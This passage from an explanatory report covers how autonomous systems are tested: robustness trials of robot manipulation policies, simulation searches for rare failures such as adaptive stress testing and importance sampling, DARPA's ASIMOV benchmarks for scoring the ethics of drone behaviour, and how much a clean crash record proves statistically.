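Delaying the arm's commands by one, three or five steps produced a steadier decline. All seven policies got worse as the delay grew, and at five steps they kept between 15.7% and 44.5% of their normal success rate.

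Two of these results look odd. TBD-VLA's success falls by a third under faint blur but no further as the blur gets stronger, so some other difference between the normal and altered runs may account for part of the loss. The collapse of OpenVLA-OFT after one distracting clause is hard to reconcile with Fei and colleagues, who found that the same policy still reached 81.5% with rewritten instructions, including ones with irrelevant details added. The cause may be technical, such as the way the test formats longer instructions, which Chen and colleagues suggest examining.

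Cui and colleagues found the most gradual decline. They varied eleven features of the robot, such as the camera's position, the strength of its movements and the wear on its gripper pads, at five levels of severity each. They did 500 runs per condition, 881,500 in total. The average success rate across all eleven features and eight policies fell from 93.2% under normal conditions to 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% as the severity rose.

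But a smooth average doesn't prove that each policy declines smoothly. If ten policies each collapse completely, but at ten different levels of rain, their average falls in ten even steps. In Cui and colleagues' results, average success at the middle level ranged by feature from 44.8% with a repositioned camera to 93.1% with errors in the reported position of the hand. An operator needs the curve for one policy and one factor, preferably with more than five points.

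### Stable results for the wrong reason

A system's performance may hold steady when an input changes because the system is ignoring that input, so a flat curve is not always a sign of competence. Rewriting the instruction had relatively little effect on many of the policies that Fei and colleagues tested. OpenVLA-OFT's success on one of the four suites hardly changed even when the researchers gave it no instruction at all. When they told policies to pick up a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. Asked for tomato sauce instead of butter, one robot picked up the butter, as it had in training.

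Zhou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the instruction with random letters or removed the object, in which case the arm grasped at air. These policies had learned which movement went with which scene, and the instructions had little effect on what they did.

This problem also affects ethical constraints that people give a robot in words. A policy that picks up butter whatever the instruction will presumably still do so when told "but don't touch the butter". A trial that only rephrases requests for butter would miss the problem, because the robot would pick up the butter anyway. Testers have to include cases where following the instruction and ignoring it lead to different actions.

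### Trials on real robots

Trials on hardware avoid the question of whether a simulation is realistic, but they introduce human bias. An operator who wants the new policy to win may arrange the objects a little more favourably for it. The light may also change during the day. The TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, describes how researchers at the Toyota Research Institute dealt with these problems in 1,800 trials on real robots:

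1. For each starting arrangement, the operator ran every policy once, in random order.
2. The operator didn't know which policy was running.
3. Between runs, the operator restored the scene by matching the live camera view to a stored image.
4. Each policy had 50 trials per task and condition.
5. Other people checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 scored runs, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of them.

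The last figure is low enough for this study, which aimed for tasks with success rates around 50%. It would be too high to confirm a 99% success rate, because the scorers would disagree more often than the robot failed.

*Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) describes 420 trials in which the operator saw only an anonymous label for each policy. The researchers dropped five further sets of trials before scoring them because they couldn't reproduce the starting layouts reliably.

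The Toyota team found that a policy trained on many tasks and then adjusted for one did better than a policy trained on that one task alone, and that the advantage grew when conditions changed. In simulation, with 200 runs per policy on each task, the broadly trained policy was clearly better on 3 of 16 tasks in normal conditions and on 10 of 16 in altered ones. Training on varied data therefore seems to reduce how much performance drops when conditions change.

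One of the simulated tasks was to turn a cup upside down. In normal conditions, the broadly trained policy succeeded in only 33.5% of runs, and in 89 of 200 runs the robot never left its starting position. This didn't happen in the altered conditions. Testers who assumed that a system does best in ordinary conditions, and so tested only extreme ones, would have missed this failure.

The team also compared the robots' performance in simulation and in reality. On two tasks, the robots did better in reality, although one would expect the simulation to be easier. On one of these tasks, this was probably because the simulation stopped runs too early. The team hasn't explained the result on the other task, which was to put a kiwi in the centre of a table.

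### Untested combinations and retrained systems

Trials support claims about the conditions tested. With eleven factors at five levels each, as in the study by Cui and colleagues, there are 55 ways to change one factor and 1,375 ways to change two. Testing every pair would take 25 times as many runs and could still miss a failure that needs three changes at once. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) adds that accuracy on a test set can inspire too much confidence, because relying on it assumes that future data will mostly resemble past data. Automated search can help find bad combinations, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

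Spreading trials over many conditions leaves few for each. Suppose testers try 66 conditions 20 times each, and the true success rate is 90% in all of them. About three conditions will show a rate of 75% or less by chance. Testers can also miss a real weakness, because a condition with a true rate of 75% has a 9% chance of producing at least 18 successes in 20 trials. They can repeat the suspicious conditions, but they have no obvious reason to repeat the ones that went well.

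The intervals also assume that trials are independent. *Physical AI* warns that trials on a robot may share an operator, a set-up or a continuous period of operation. If one badly mounted camera affects all 20 trials, testers learn less from them than they would from 20 trials that were each set up separately.

Finally, a confidence interval describes one trained policy. The Toyota team stresses that its results don't capture the randomness of training, and *Mulligan* says the same of its hardware trials. Training a network again on the same data can produce a policy with different weak points, because training involves random choices. To measure this variation, engineers have to train several policies and test each one, as *Mulligan* does in simulation with five training runs.

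Extra training made the robot policy OpenVLA-OFT more robust mainly to the kinds of change that the training contained. Fei and colleagues trained a version of it on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations with varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting position for the arm. When Cui and colleagues tested the retrained policy on a miscalibrated arm, it succeeded in 66.3% of runs, about the same as the original's 67.3%.

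Changing a setting outside the network can also degrade performance. Cosmos Policy, another policy that Cui and colleagues tested, succeeded in 97.3% of normal runs but only 41.9% of runs in which the controller ran faster or slower than the usual 20 times a second. An engineer who changes the controller's rate in a software update has to measure the envelope again, even though the network hasn't changed.

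## Searching simulations for rare failures

If an autonomous taxi passes a stopped school bus only once in a million encounters, simulating encounters at random is a slow way to find the failure.

### The cost of random sampling

Let p be the probability that the system fails. Testers draw n scenarios at random, in the proportions in which they occur on the road, and count k failures. Their estimate of p is k/n, and its standard error, the typical distance from the true value, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by p gives the relative error:

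relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

The approximation holds when p is small. For a relative error of 10%, np has to be 100, so testers need to see about 100 failures. If p is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs. Even then, the estimate has a one in three chance of being off by more than 10%. Reducing that chance to one in twenty takes 384 million runs.

Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, used CARLA, a detailed driving simulator in which runs took about five minutes on average. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one computer about 950 years. Even showing that the failure probability p is below one in a million would take three million runs without a failure, or about 28 years.

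Nearly all of these runs would be uneventful, so engineers have several ways to concentrate on the informative ones. Boundary search finds the conditions at which the outcome changes, adaptive stress testing finds likely ways to fail, and importance sampling estimates how often failures happen.

### Boundary search

*Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory built for military test ranges. The tool searches for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the autonomous system's performance. Far from a boundary, the system almost certainly succeeds or almost certainly fails, so another run there adds little information.

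In one of their tests, a simulated underwater vehicle has to reach a goal and then a recovery point before its battery runs out. Three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide, can be in different places, so six numbers describe a scenario. The search works as follows:

1. It runs a first batch of scenarios and scores each one.
2. It fits a statistical model to the scores. For any untried scenario, the model predicts the score, how steeply the score changes nearby and how uncertain the prediction is.
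3. It rates possible new scenarios by (steepness)<sup>g</sup> × (uncertainty)<sup>v</sup>, where engineers choose g and v.
4. It runs the highest-rated scenarios, adds the results to the model and repeats.
5. It groups the results into performance modes, which are distinct types of outcome. Here there are four, because the vehicle may reach both points, only the goal, only the recovery point or neither.
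6. It matches scenarios with their nearest neighbours in a different mode.

The rating needs both factors because steepness alone would keep sending the search back to a boundary it had already found, and uncertainty alone would spread the runs evenly.

The matched scenarios help engineers diagnose failures. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, shows a pair in which the vehicle follows the same path until it meets a barrier. It gets around the barrier in one scenario but not in the other, so engineers can examine what differs at the barrier.

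The method needs many more runs as the number of parameters grows. On an artificial test problem with two parameters and known boundaries, Mullins's fastest search covered the boundaries in under 1,000 runs. On a similar problem with three parameters, it needed more than 10,000 runs to cover 90% of them. When Mullins added up to ten parameters that made no difference, the search did little better than evenly spread runs until he modified it to give less weight to parameters with little influence.

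Mullins then tested a more complicated underwater mission with 18 parameters, including the start time and the positions of obstacles. He compared about 850,000 evenly spread runs with about 880,000 runs chosen by the search. The search shifted samples from the most common type of boundary to the others, whose shares each grew by at least half. But its matched scenarios were only 4% to 8% closer together than those from the evenly spread runs.

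That is a modest gain for so many runs. The vehicle's program was also handwritten, and its designers made it a poor decision-maker so that every performance mode would occur reasonably often. The study therefore shows that the search can map frequent failures, but not that it can find the one-in-a-million failures of a good system.

### Adaptive stress testing

A tester can make almost any driving system fail in simulation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment. A tester learns little about the system from such a crash, so the paper's method searches for the most likely path to a failure.

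At each time step, the simulator adds a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or another driver's manoeuvre. Engineers supply the probability of each disturbance in each situation. The probability of a whole sequence is then the product

p(x<sub>0</sub> | s<sub>0</sub>) × p(x<sub>1</sub> | s<sub>1</sub>) × p(x<sub>2</sub> | s<sub>2</sub>) × …

where x<sub>t</sub> is the disturbance at step t and s<sub>t</sub> is the state of the simulation. The aim is to find the sequence with the largest product among those that end in failure.

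Lee and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. The program plays the system's opponent:

1. At each step it chooses a disturbance and earns the logarithm of that disturbance's probability. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so likelier sequences earn more.
2. If the run ends in failure, it earns a bonus.
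3. If the run ends without a failure, it pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, such as the number of metres by which two vehicles missed each other.
4. In later runs it returns more often to promising sequences, but it keeps trying others.

If the bonus is large enough, the program first learns to cause a failure and then looks for likelier ones.

Suppose a simulated taxi passes a stopped school bus in two scenarios. In one, glare hides the stop arm in three images in a row, with a probability of 0.1 for each image. In the other, a fallen branch hides the arm throughout, with a probability of 0.0001. The natural logarithms of the three glare probabilities add up to −6.9, while the logarithm of the branch probability is −9.2. The search therefore ranks the glare case higher, as it is ten times as likely.

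According to Lee and colleagues, a good miss distance can greatly speed up the search, because without one the program can't distinguish a near miss from an uneventful run. For the school-bus rule, engineers could measure how far the taxi was from passing the bus, so the method suits that rule as well as it suits collisions. Nearly treating a passenger unfairly is harder to define, so engineers would need a way to score fairness before testing it in simulation.

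Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes the ACAS Xu networks described earlier. They searched for the most likely near-collisions between two or three aircraft and reported them to the developers. The software came as a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't see, so they controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. This worked because the same seeds always produce the same encounter.

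A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for failures that occur in only one of them. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor. Engineers could also use it to check whether retraining a network has introduced new weaknesses. In another application, *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found more failures, and more likely ones, than the baseline methods did.

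The most likely path is only as realistic as the probabilities that engineers supply. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft. Under that assumption, if glare has a 0.1 probability of hiding the stop arm in each image, the probability that it does so in three consecutive images is 0.001. But if glare in one image almost guarantees glare in the next two, the probability for all three is close to 0.1.

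Knowing the most likely path to failure also gives engineers little information about the total probability of failure, which they need to verify a required success rate. If a thousand other paths are each half as likely, together they are 500 times as likely as the one the search returns.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the total by making failures artificially common and then correcting for this. Let f(x) be the probability of scenario x on the road, and let I(x) be 1 if the system fails in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of failure is

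p = Σ f(x) I(x)

Testers choose a second distribution, g, that makes dangerous scenarios more common. Multiplying and dividing by g(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ g(x) × [f(x)/g(x)] × I(x)

The right-hand side is the average of I(x) f(x)/g(x) over scenarios drawn from g. Testers can therefore draw n scenarios from g and calculate

p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(x<sub>i</sub>) f(x<sub>i</sub>)/g(x<sub>i</sub>)

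The ratio f(x)/g(x) is the scenario's weight. If g makes a scenario a thousand times as common as it is on the road, a failure in that scenario counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as g leaves some chance of drawing every scenario in which the system can fail.

For example, suppose a taxi passes a stopped school bus only when the sun is low, its camera is dirty and the stop arm is bent. If each condition has a probability of 0.01 and they are independent, p is 0.01<sup>3</sup>, or one in a million. The calculation goes as follows:

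1. In the simulator, testers raise the probability of each condition to 0.5. All three now occur together in one run in eight.
2. Each failure has a weight of (0.01/0.5)<sup>3</sup>, or 0.000008.
3. Out of 800 runs, about 100 end in failure.
4. The estimate is 100 × 0.000008/800, which is one in a million.

About 700 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%, while random sampling needs 100 million. But the example assumes the testers already know which conditions cause failures.

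If they don't, software can search for a good g. Litton, Drusinsky and Michael (2024) explain one technique, the cross-entropy method, in *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems*. It draws a batch of scenarios, scores them and keeps the best-scoring ones, such as those closest to failure. It then adjusts the distribution to make similar scenarios more likely, and repeats. They adapt the method to collect examples of correct and incorrect behaviour, and use these to train a classifier that can then assess the system's behaviour in operation. The classifier is also a learned component, so someone has to verify it too.

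A poor choice of g can produce an estimate that looks precise but is badly wrong. Suppose the taxi also fails whenever a bus has unusual reflective paint, which occurs with probability one in 100,000, and the testers left that probability unchanged. The true failure probability is then about 11 in a million, but the testers have a 99.3% chance of never drawing such a bus in 700 runs. If they never draw one, they would report about one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%. A search that concentrates on the first failures it finds can easily cause this mistake.

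Errors in f also matter, and running more simulations doesn't correct them. If low sun, a dirty camera and a bent stop arm are each twice as common as the testers believe, the first kind of failure is eight times as likely as they calculate. If the conditions tend to occur together, for example on winter mornings, the error could be far larger.

### Speeding up tests in traffic

Traffic makes it harder to choose dangerous scenarios, because a crash may depend on what several drivers do over many seconds. A University of Michigan team that included Shuo Feng trained neural networks to control the vehicles around the car under test. Dangerous moments are so rare in ordinary driving data that a network learns little from them. The team's method, dense reinforcement learning, removes the uneventful stretches and joins up the dangerous moments that remain. Mcity, part of the university, gives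 another driver running a red light as an example of such a moment.

In 2023 the team reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. An evaluation that needs 100 million ordinary runs would then need between 1,000 and 100,000.

The researchers tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with simulated vehicles. Because the car was real, they didn't need to model how it brakes and steers. The results still depend on how realistically the simulated drivers behave. Because the other vehicles were simulated, such tests also provide little evidence about whether the car's cameras would detect real ones.

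### Finding harmful detector errors

Some errors by a learned component are harmless. In Sharifi's example, a car's object detector mistakes an animal crossing the road for a pedestrian, and the car correctly stops. Sharifi therefore searched for combinations of driving scenarios and detector outputs on the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. Sharifi tested Pylot, an open-source driving system, against the requirement that it stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front.

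A combination has 29 values. Seven describe the scenario, including the road, the weather and the number of pedestrians. The other 22 give the detector's reports on up to two objects, such as what they are and where they appear in the image. The search chooses these reports instead of taking them from the detector's neural network.

Sharifi's method uses one population of scenarios and another of detector outputs. It simulates combinations of the two, keeps the members that performed best with any partner, and recombines and randomly changes them to create new ones. Because pedestrians in CARLA move at random, the same combination may be safe in one run and unsafe in the next. Sharifi therefore defined the boundary as the region where 10% of similar combinations are unsafe.

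Each search ran 1,300 simulations, which took about two and a half days of computing, and Sharifi repeated each search ten times. The table shows the average number of distinct combinations near the boundary that each method found. The tolerance is how far the share of nearby combinations that are unsafe may be from the 10% target.

| Tolerance | Random search | Standard genetic algorithm | Sharifi's method |
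|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 |
| 0.20 | 19.0 | 94.1 | 315.4 |

Both guided methods did far better than random search. Sharifi's method had a large advantage over the standard one only at the looser tolerances, where combinations farther from the boundary also count as near it. With a target of 10% and a tolerance of 0.20, even a region with no unsafe combinations seems to count as near the boundary. At a tolerance of 0.05, the two methods performed about equally, although Sharifi's found twice as many combinations when they had to differ more from one another.

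The results can help engineers decide which detector reports a runtime monitor should treat as dangerous. They don't show how often the real detector makes such reports.

### From simulation to open water

In November 2017, Mullins's team checked some of its simulated results by running the missions with a real underwater vehicle at a naval test range in Keyport. They had simulated 120,000 scenarios but had time for only 24 tests on the water, so they selected five pairs of scenarios. In each pair, a small change was supposed to produce a different outcome.

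Two pairs went as predicted, though bad weather allowed only one run of the second. In a third, the vehicle abandoned a waypoint as expected but then took a different route. In the other two pairs, both scenarios gave the same outcome, so the predicted boundary didn't appear until the team changed the scenarios by hand, for example by giving the vehicle less battery charge.

The team found two causes. The simulator's tide data had almost no relationship to the real currents, and the real vehicle moved at a different speed from the simulated one. (Mullins describes it as faster in one place and slower in another.) Both errors shifted all the boundaries in a similar way, which matters most for scenarios chosen for being close to a boundary.

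Mullins counts the demonstration as a success because the team had predicted all the observed behaviour, either in the original search or in extra simulations that slightly varied the chosen scenarios. This standard is generous, since a prediction that allows several outcomes is easier to fulfil. But the team did learn from the extra simulations which pairs were unreliable, and it had prepared modified versions in advance.

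Mullins suggests measuring such shifts during field tests and correcting the remaining predictions automatically. *Data-Driven Methods for Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (Quindlen, 2018) presents a related method that transfers predictions from a simulator to experiments and chooses the experiments so that few of them end in failure.

A learned component adds another difficulty, because it may react to details that differ between simulated and real images. It also isn't obvious whether a simulation will overstate or understate the system's performance. The robot arms in the Toyota trials did better in reality than in simulation on two tasks.

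Searching can magnify the effect of such differences. If the simulator draws a stop arm incorrectly from one angle and the taxi fails to recognise it, the search will count this as a failure and concentrate on that angle. Engineers therefore have to check whether the failures they find can happen outside the simulator. World models, which are simulators made from neural networks trained on recordings, have a similar weakness because the recordings contain few examples of the rare events that the search is looking for.

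### When a search finds nothing

A search covers only situations that its parameters can produce. Mullins's 18 parameters included obstacles, time windows and the order of tasks, but not a broken sonar, so no number of runs would show what the vehicle does when its sonar fails. Similarly, if a simulator always draws stop arms fully extended, no search will show how a taxi reacts to one stuck halfway.

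Lee and colleagues note that methods which search for failures can handle much larger systems than formal verification, but "generally cannot prove the absence of failures". Even within the chosen parameters, a search may miss a failure because it stopped too early or concentrated on the wrong region.

If 100,000 random runs produce no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability in the simulated conditions is below about 3 in 100,000. They can't draw that conclusion from a boundary search or a stress test, because those methods don't choose scenarios in the proportions in which they occur. Importance sampling can be especially misleading when no run fails, because the estimated failure probability and the usual estimate of its standard error are then both zero.

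## Scoring ethical behaviour in simulation

Engineers can also use simulation to grade how a system behaves when a mission raises ethical questions. The US military research agency DARPA is funding attempts to do this for autonomous weapons.

### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) is a call for researchers to propose benchmarks (standard tests) that measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready a system is to carry it out ethically. DARPA chose weapons as the hardest case. Google DeepMind's robot-safety tests, which *ARC* (2026) describes, are also called ASIMOV but are separate.

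The new scale, Autonomy Readiness Levels, is modelled on Technology Readiness Levels, which engineers have used since the 1970s to rate how mature a technology is. It would rate how ready a system is under each of the Defense Department's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A drone might reach level 5 for "responsible" and level 8 for "equitable".

DARPA also set targets for the benchmarks themselves. Coverage is the share of scenarios that a benchmark can score properly, and its target rises from 80% in the first phase to 95% in the second. Repeatability is the share of slightly varied scenarios that get the right level, and its target rises from 68% to 95%. In DARPA's example, 30 of 50 similar scenarios get the same scores, so repeatability is 60%.

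Counting agreement in this way is a weak check. A benchmark that gave every drone level 5 would be 100% repeatable. An accurate benchmark might be less repeatable, because its scores should change wherever a learned component's performance collapses.

DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December, with recipients including the weapons makers Lockheed Martin and RTX, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said at the time, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". According to Defense One's *The big AI research DARPA is funding this year* (2024), the agency had requested $22 million for the programme, up from $5 million the year before.

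The programme was planned as two one-year phases, the second optional, so it would finish around the end of 2026 if DARPA took up the option. DARPA doesn't appear to have announced a second phase, and its programme page, *ASIMOV*, lists aims but no results. The rules a benchmark must reflect may also change. In July 2026, The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon* reported that the Pentagon was rewriting its policy on autonomous weapons.

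Two groups with DARPA funding have published their approaches.

### Separate scores for law and ethics

Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, start from the claim that a weapon acts ethically. Nobody can test that claim directly, so they break it into five claims, one for each principle, and keep breaking these down until simulation or other evidence can support each piece. The result is a form of assurance case. (Arkin also led the design of the ethical governor described earlier.)

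In their example, a drone may attack small enemy convoys inside designated zones. It finds one, but there is a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a lone taxi to the south. A simulator generates many variants of this scene. The drone's readiness level then depends on three assessments:

- the ethical difficulty of the mission, which assessors score before the simulation
- the ethical capability of the weapon, which they also score beforehand, from its specifications, design and test records
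- its ethical activity, meaning what it does in each simulated mission

The readiness level has a number for legal compliance and optional letters for ethics beyond the law. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean percentage improvements on that minimum. A stands for "double intention", the principle that an attacker must actively try to reduce civilian casualties and accept the burden of doing so, and B stands for honour.

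Suppose it would be lawful to attack the convoy while it is near the hospital. A drone that attacked at once might score 1, while one that waited until the convoy had moved away might score 1A.

The clear advantage of keeping the two parts separate is that no number of letters can make up for a zero. The numbers above 1 are harder to interpret. The law of war doesn't quantify "excessive" civilian harm, so it isn't obvious what complying 20% better would mean. Arkin and colleagues give no formula for combining the three assessments and report no scores for any weapon.

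### How REBAR rates difficulty

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar breakdown to produce scores. For a search drone, it divides the five principles into 43 attributes, the attributes into 121 behaviours and the behaviours into 135 observables, which software can check in the records of a simulated flight. For example, the object detection attribute includes the behaviour of detecting objects relevant to the task, and one observable for that behaviour is detecting a particular vehicle. A language model turns a written description of the mission into simulator settings, and other software generates variations.

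Each observable has a table that converts the settings into an "ethical difficulty" of up to 100. The published example is for recognising vehicles, and one of its configurations works out like this:

| Factor | Setting | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Time from solar noon | 5 hours | about 66 |
| Rain | level 1 | 20 |
| Fog | level 2 | 30 |
| Altitude | 3,000 metres | about 51 |

The difficulty of the run is the lowest of the four values, 20, because a success in light rain doesn't show that the drone can cope with heavy rain, however high it was flying.

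This rule avoids overstating successes, but it can make failures misleading. If a drone fails in the thickest fog on a dry day, the rain factor sets the difficulty at 10, so it counts as a failure in an easy scenario.

To pass this observable, the drone must recognise the vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show it. A pass receives a score equal to the run's difficulty, adjusted by up to four points according to the margin. A failure receives no score, rather than a score of zero.

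### Why failing can raise the score

Diller and colleagues illustrate the scoring with one attribute that has two behaviours. The first has two observables, with difficulties of 30 and 80, and the second has one, with a difficulty of 50. "Confidence" here means the share of observables that the drone passes, not statistical confidence.

| | Observable 1 (30) | Observable 2 (80) | Observable 3 (50) | Attribute's score | Confidence |
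|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | pass | pass | pass | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | fail | pass | pass | 50 | 66% |
| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

The scores come about as follows:

1. In run 1, the first behaviour gets the lower of 30 and 80, which is 30. The second gets 50. The attribute gets the lower of these, 30.
2. In run 2, observable 1 has no score, so the first behaviour gets 80. The second still gets 50, and the attribute gets the lower of 80 and 50, which is 50.
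3. The drone passed two of the three observables in run 2, so confidence falls to 66%.

The score describes how hard the passed observables were, and failed observables affect only the confidence. The score rises because the drone failed the easiest observable, which had been lowering it.

Anyone who compared drones by score alone could therefore pick the wrong one. A drone that passes everything in both runs scores 30 with 100% confidence, while one that fails only observable 1 both times scores 50 with 66% confidence, even though the first drone passed everything the second did and observable 1 as well.

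Even the two numbers together don't identify the failure. If the drone had failed observable 3 in run 2, the confidence would still be 66%, and the score would be 30. It matters a great deal whether the drone failed to identify the vehicle or marked a target beside a bystander, so a reader needs the results for each observable.

Read literally, the paper's confidence formula counts an attribute's behaviours, whereas the published example counts its observables. Counting observables is safer because both behaviours still have a score in run 2, so the formula would give the attribute 100% confidence and hide the failure at that level.

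But counting observables can still hide a serious violation among minor successes. If all 135 counted equally in one overall figure, a drone that failed only the observable about bystanders would have a confidence of 99.3%. Under Arkin's scheme, if that failure made the attack illegal, the legal score would be zero. Weighting is another option, and *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes deriving weights automatically for attributes such as proportionality and the protection of one's own forces, though people would still have to decide whether the weights are acceptable.

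### A drone that ignored bystanders

Diller and colleagues tested a simple program that flies a simulated quadcopter over an area to find and report military equipment, such as a mobile radar. They ran 215 configurations with 12 levels of difficulty, varying the direction of approach, how well the targets were concealed, how many civilians there were, and how close they were. They didn't vary the weather factors from the example above.

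Diller and colleagues chart the results for five attributes and eight of the 12 levels but don't list the numbers. The drone did well at recognising bystanders, recognising enemy people and vehicles, detecting objects in general and completing its mission. It did badly at holding back from marking targets near bystanders, even at low difficulty. The researchers conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

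The drone recognised bystanders well, so poor perception is probably not the explanation. The researchers list three conditions for engaging a target: a confident detection, sightings from several viewpoints and the same label in consecutive frames. These all help establish what the object is, but none concerns who is standing next to it, so the drone may have had no rule about bystanders. Engineers could write one and use a model checker to verify that the drone's decisions follow it.

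In this experiment, the drone was competent but behaved badly. The same simulated flights were used to measure both, so the result doesn't mean that ethical behaviour is harder to verify than competence.

The evidence for the bad result is stronger than the evidence for the good ones. The 215 configurations come to about 18 per level of difficulty. If the drone completed its mission in all 18 at some level, its true success rate there could still be as low as 81%. If it spared the bystanders in only 9 of 18, the true rate is almost certainly below 75%, which is enough to reject it. (The runs may be less varied than their number suggests, because the published settings allow only 72 combinations. The others presumably differ in details such as the placement of objects.)

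### Weather in an ethical score

The factors in REBAR's worked example of ethical difficulty are rain, fog, altitude and time of day. These make vehicles harder to see but don't change what the drone ought to do, so a drone with a better camera would get a higher ethical score than one with identical decision rules and a worse camera. REBAR also has a five-point scale of "ethical tension", which it again illustrates with differences in visibility. Finding an object in an open field on a clear day is at level 1, and finding it in a cluttered place in the rain is at level 5.

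Weather is a natural choice for an observable about recognising vehicles, and the number and closeness of civilians in the experiments have more to do with ethics. But the recognition observables count towards the same readiness levels as the other observables, so part of the ethical score measures competence at perception.

In its call for proposals, DARPA had instead asked for tests of a weapon's ethical performance "independently from its technical performance", and explicitly ruled out measuring how well object detection works. Yet its list of possible observables includes object detection and weather.

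REBAR lets testers separate the two by replacing the drone's vision system with ground truth, the simulator's record of what is where. Any remaining violations come from the drone's decisions. In the earlier formula for passing a school bus, m + (1 − m)q, this sets the miss rate m to zero and leaves q, the rate at which the system breaks the rule despite correct information.

Suppose two drones each mark targets near bystanders in 20% of runs. When the simulator gives them ground truth in place of their vision systems' output, the first does so in 2% of runs and the second in 19%. Both would get the same combined score, although the first needs a better vision system and the second needs better rules. Diller and colleagues don't report such a comparison for their own drone.

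There is still a good case for scoring perception and decisions together. A bystander is in the same danger whether the drone failed to see them or ignored them, and a commander has to decide whether to deploy the drone as a complete system. The law of war also requires an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians, which is impossible without recognising them.

Giving the drone perfect information also prevents testers from checking whether it holds back when it can't see well, which is an important ethical test. If a drone confidently marks targets in thick fog, testing it with ground truth would hide that fault. REBAR lets testers degrade the ground truth by a chosen amount, so they could check whether the drone becomes more cautious as its information gets worse. An ethical score should include performance in fog if it measures how the drone responds to poor visibility, and not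 only how well it sees.

### Choosing what to score

Some critics doubt that anyone can quantify ethics. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for robot arms control, told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative" and that people develop moral character by learning from poor decisions. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, replied in effect that it would be useful to find out more definitively. Software can count how often a drone marks a target within a given distance of a bystander, but it can't determine what that distance should be, which is a question of validation.

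Weapons makers may also have an interest in the answers. A philosopher from a team that DARPA rejected complained to The New Republic that Raytheon, now part of RTX, would be working out the ethics of weapons it was going to make. The concern applies to any benchmark with adjustable settings, including REBAR, whose users can edit the difficulty tables. If a manufacturer raised the difficulty of fog level 3 from 40 to 60, the same drone could score higher in runs where fog sets the difficulty. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same tables.

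Simulation also can't assess most of what some of the five principles require. DARPA's examples for "equitable" and "traceable" are steps that developers take, such as reducing bias in training and keeping records that others can audit. Assessors have to check these steps by inspecting the developers' work, as Arkin and colleagues do when they score capability. Diller and colleagues add that simulation can't measure whether a drone's physical kill switch is reliable or its hardware withstands tampering.

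## Crash records and accident investigations

Once a system is on the road, its driving record provides evidence that doesn't depend on how accurately a simulator reproduces buses or glare. But deaths and serious injuries are rare even among human drivers, so measuring their rate takes many miles, and developers change the software while those miles accumulate.

### How much a clean record proves

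Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis has driven n miles without a death. Let p be the probability of a death in any one mile, and assume that it is the same for every mile and that the miles are independent. The probability of such a clean record is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find out which values of p the record rules out:

1. Set the probability of a clean record to 5%, so (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.
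2. Take logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. This means that if p were above 3/n, a record this clean would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring, not that the taxis have a 95% probability of being safe.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 rate on American roads, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

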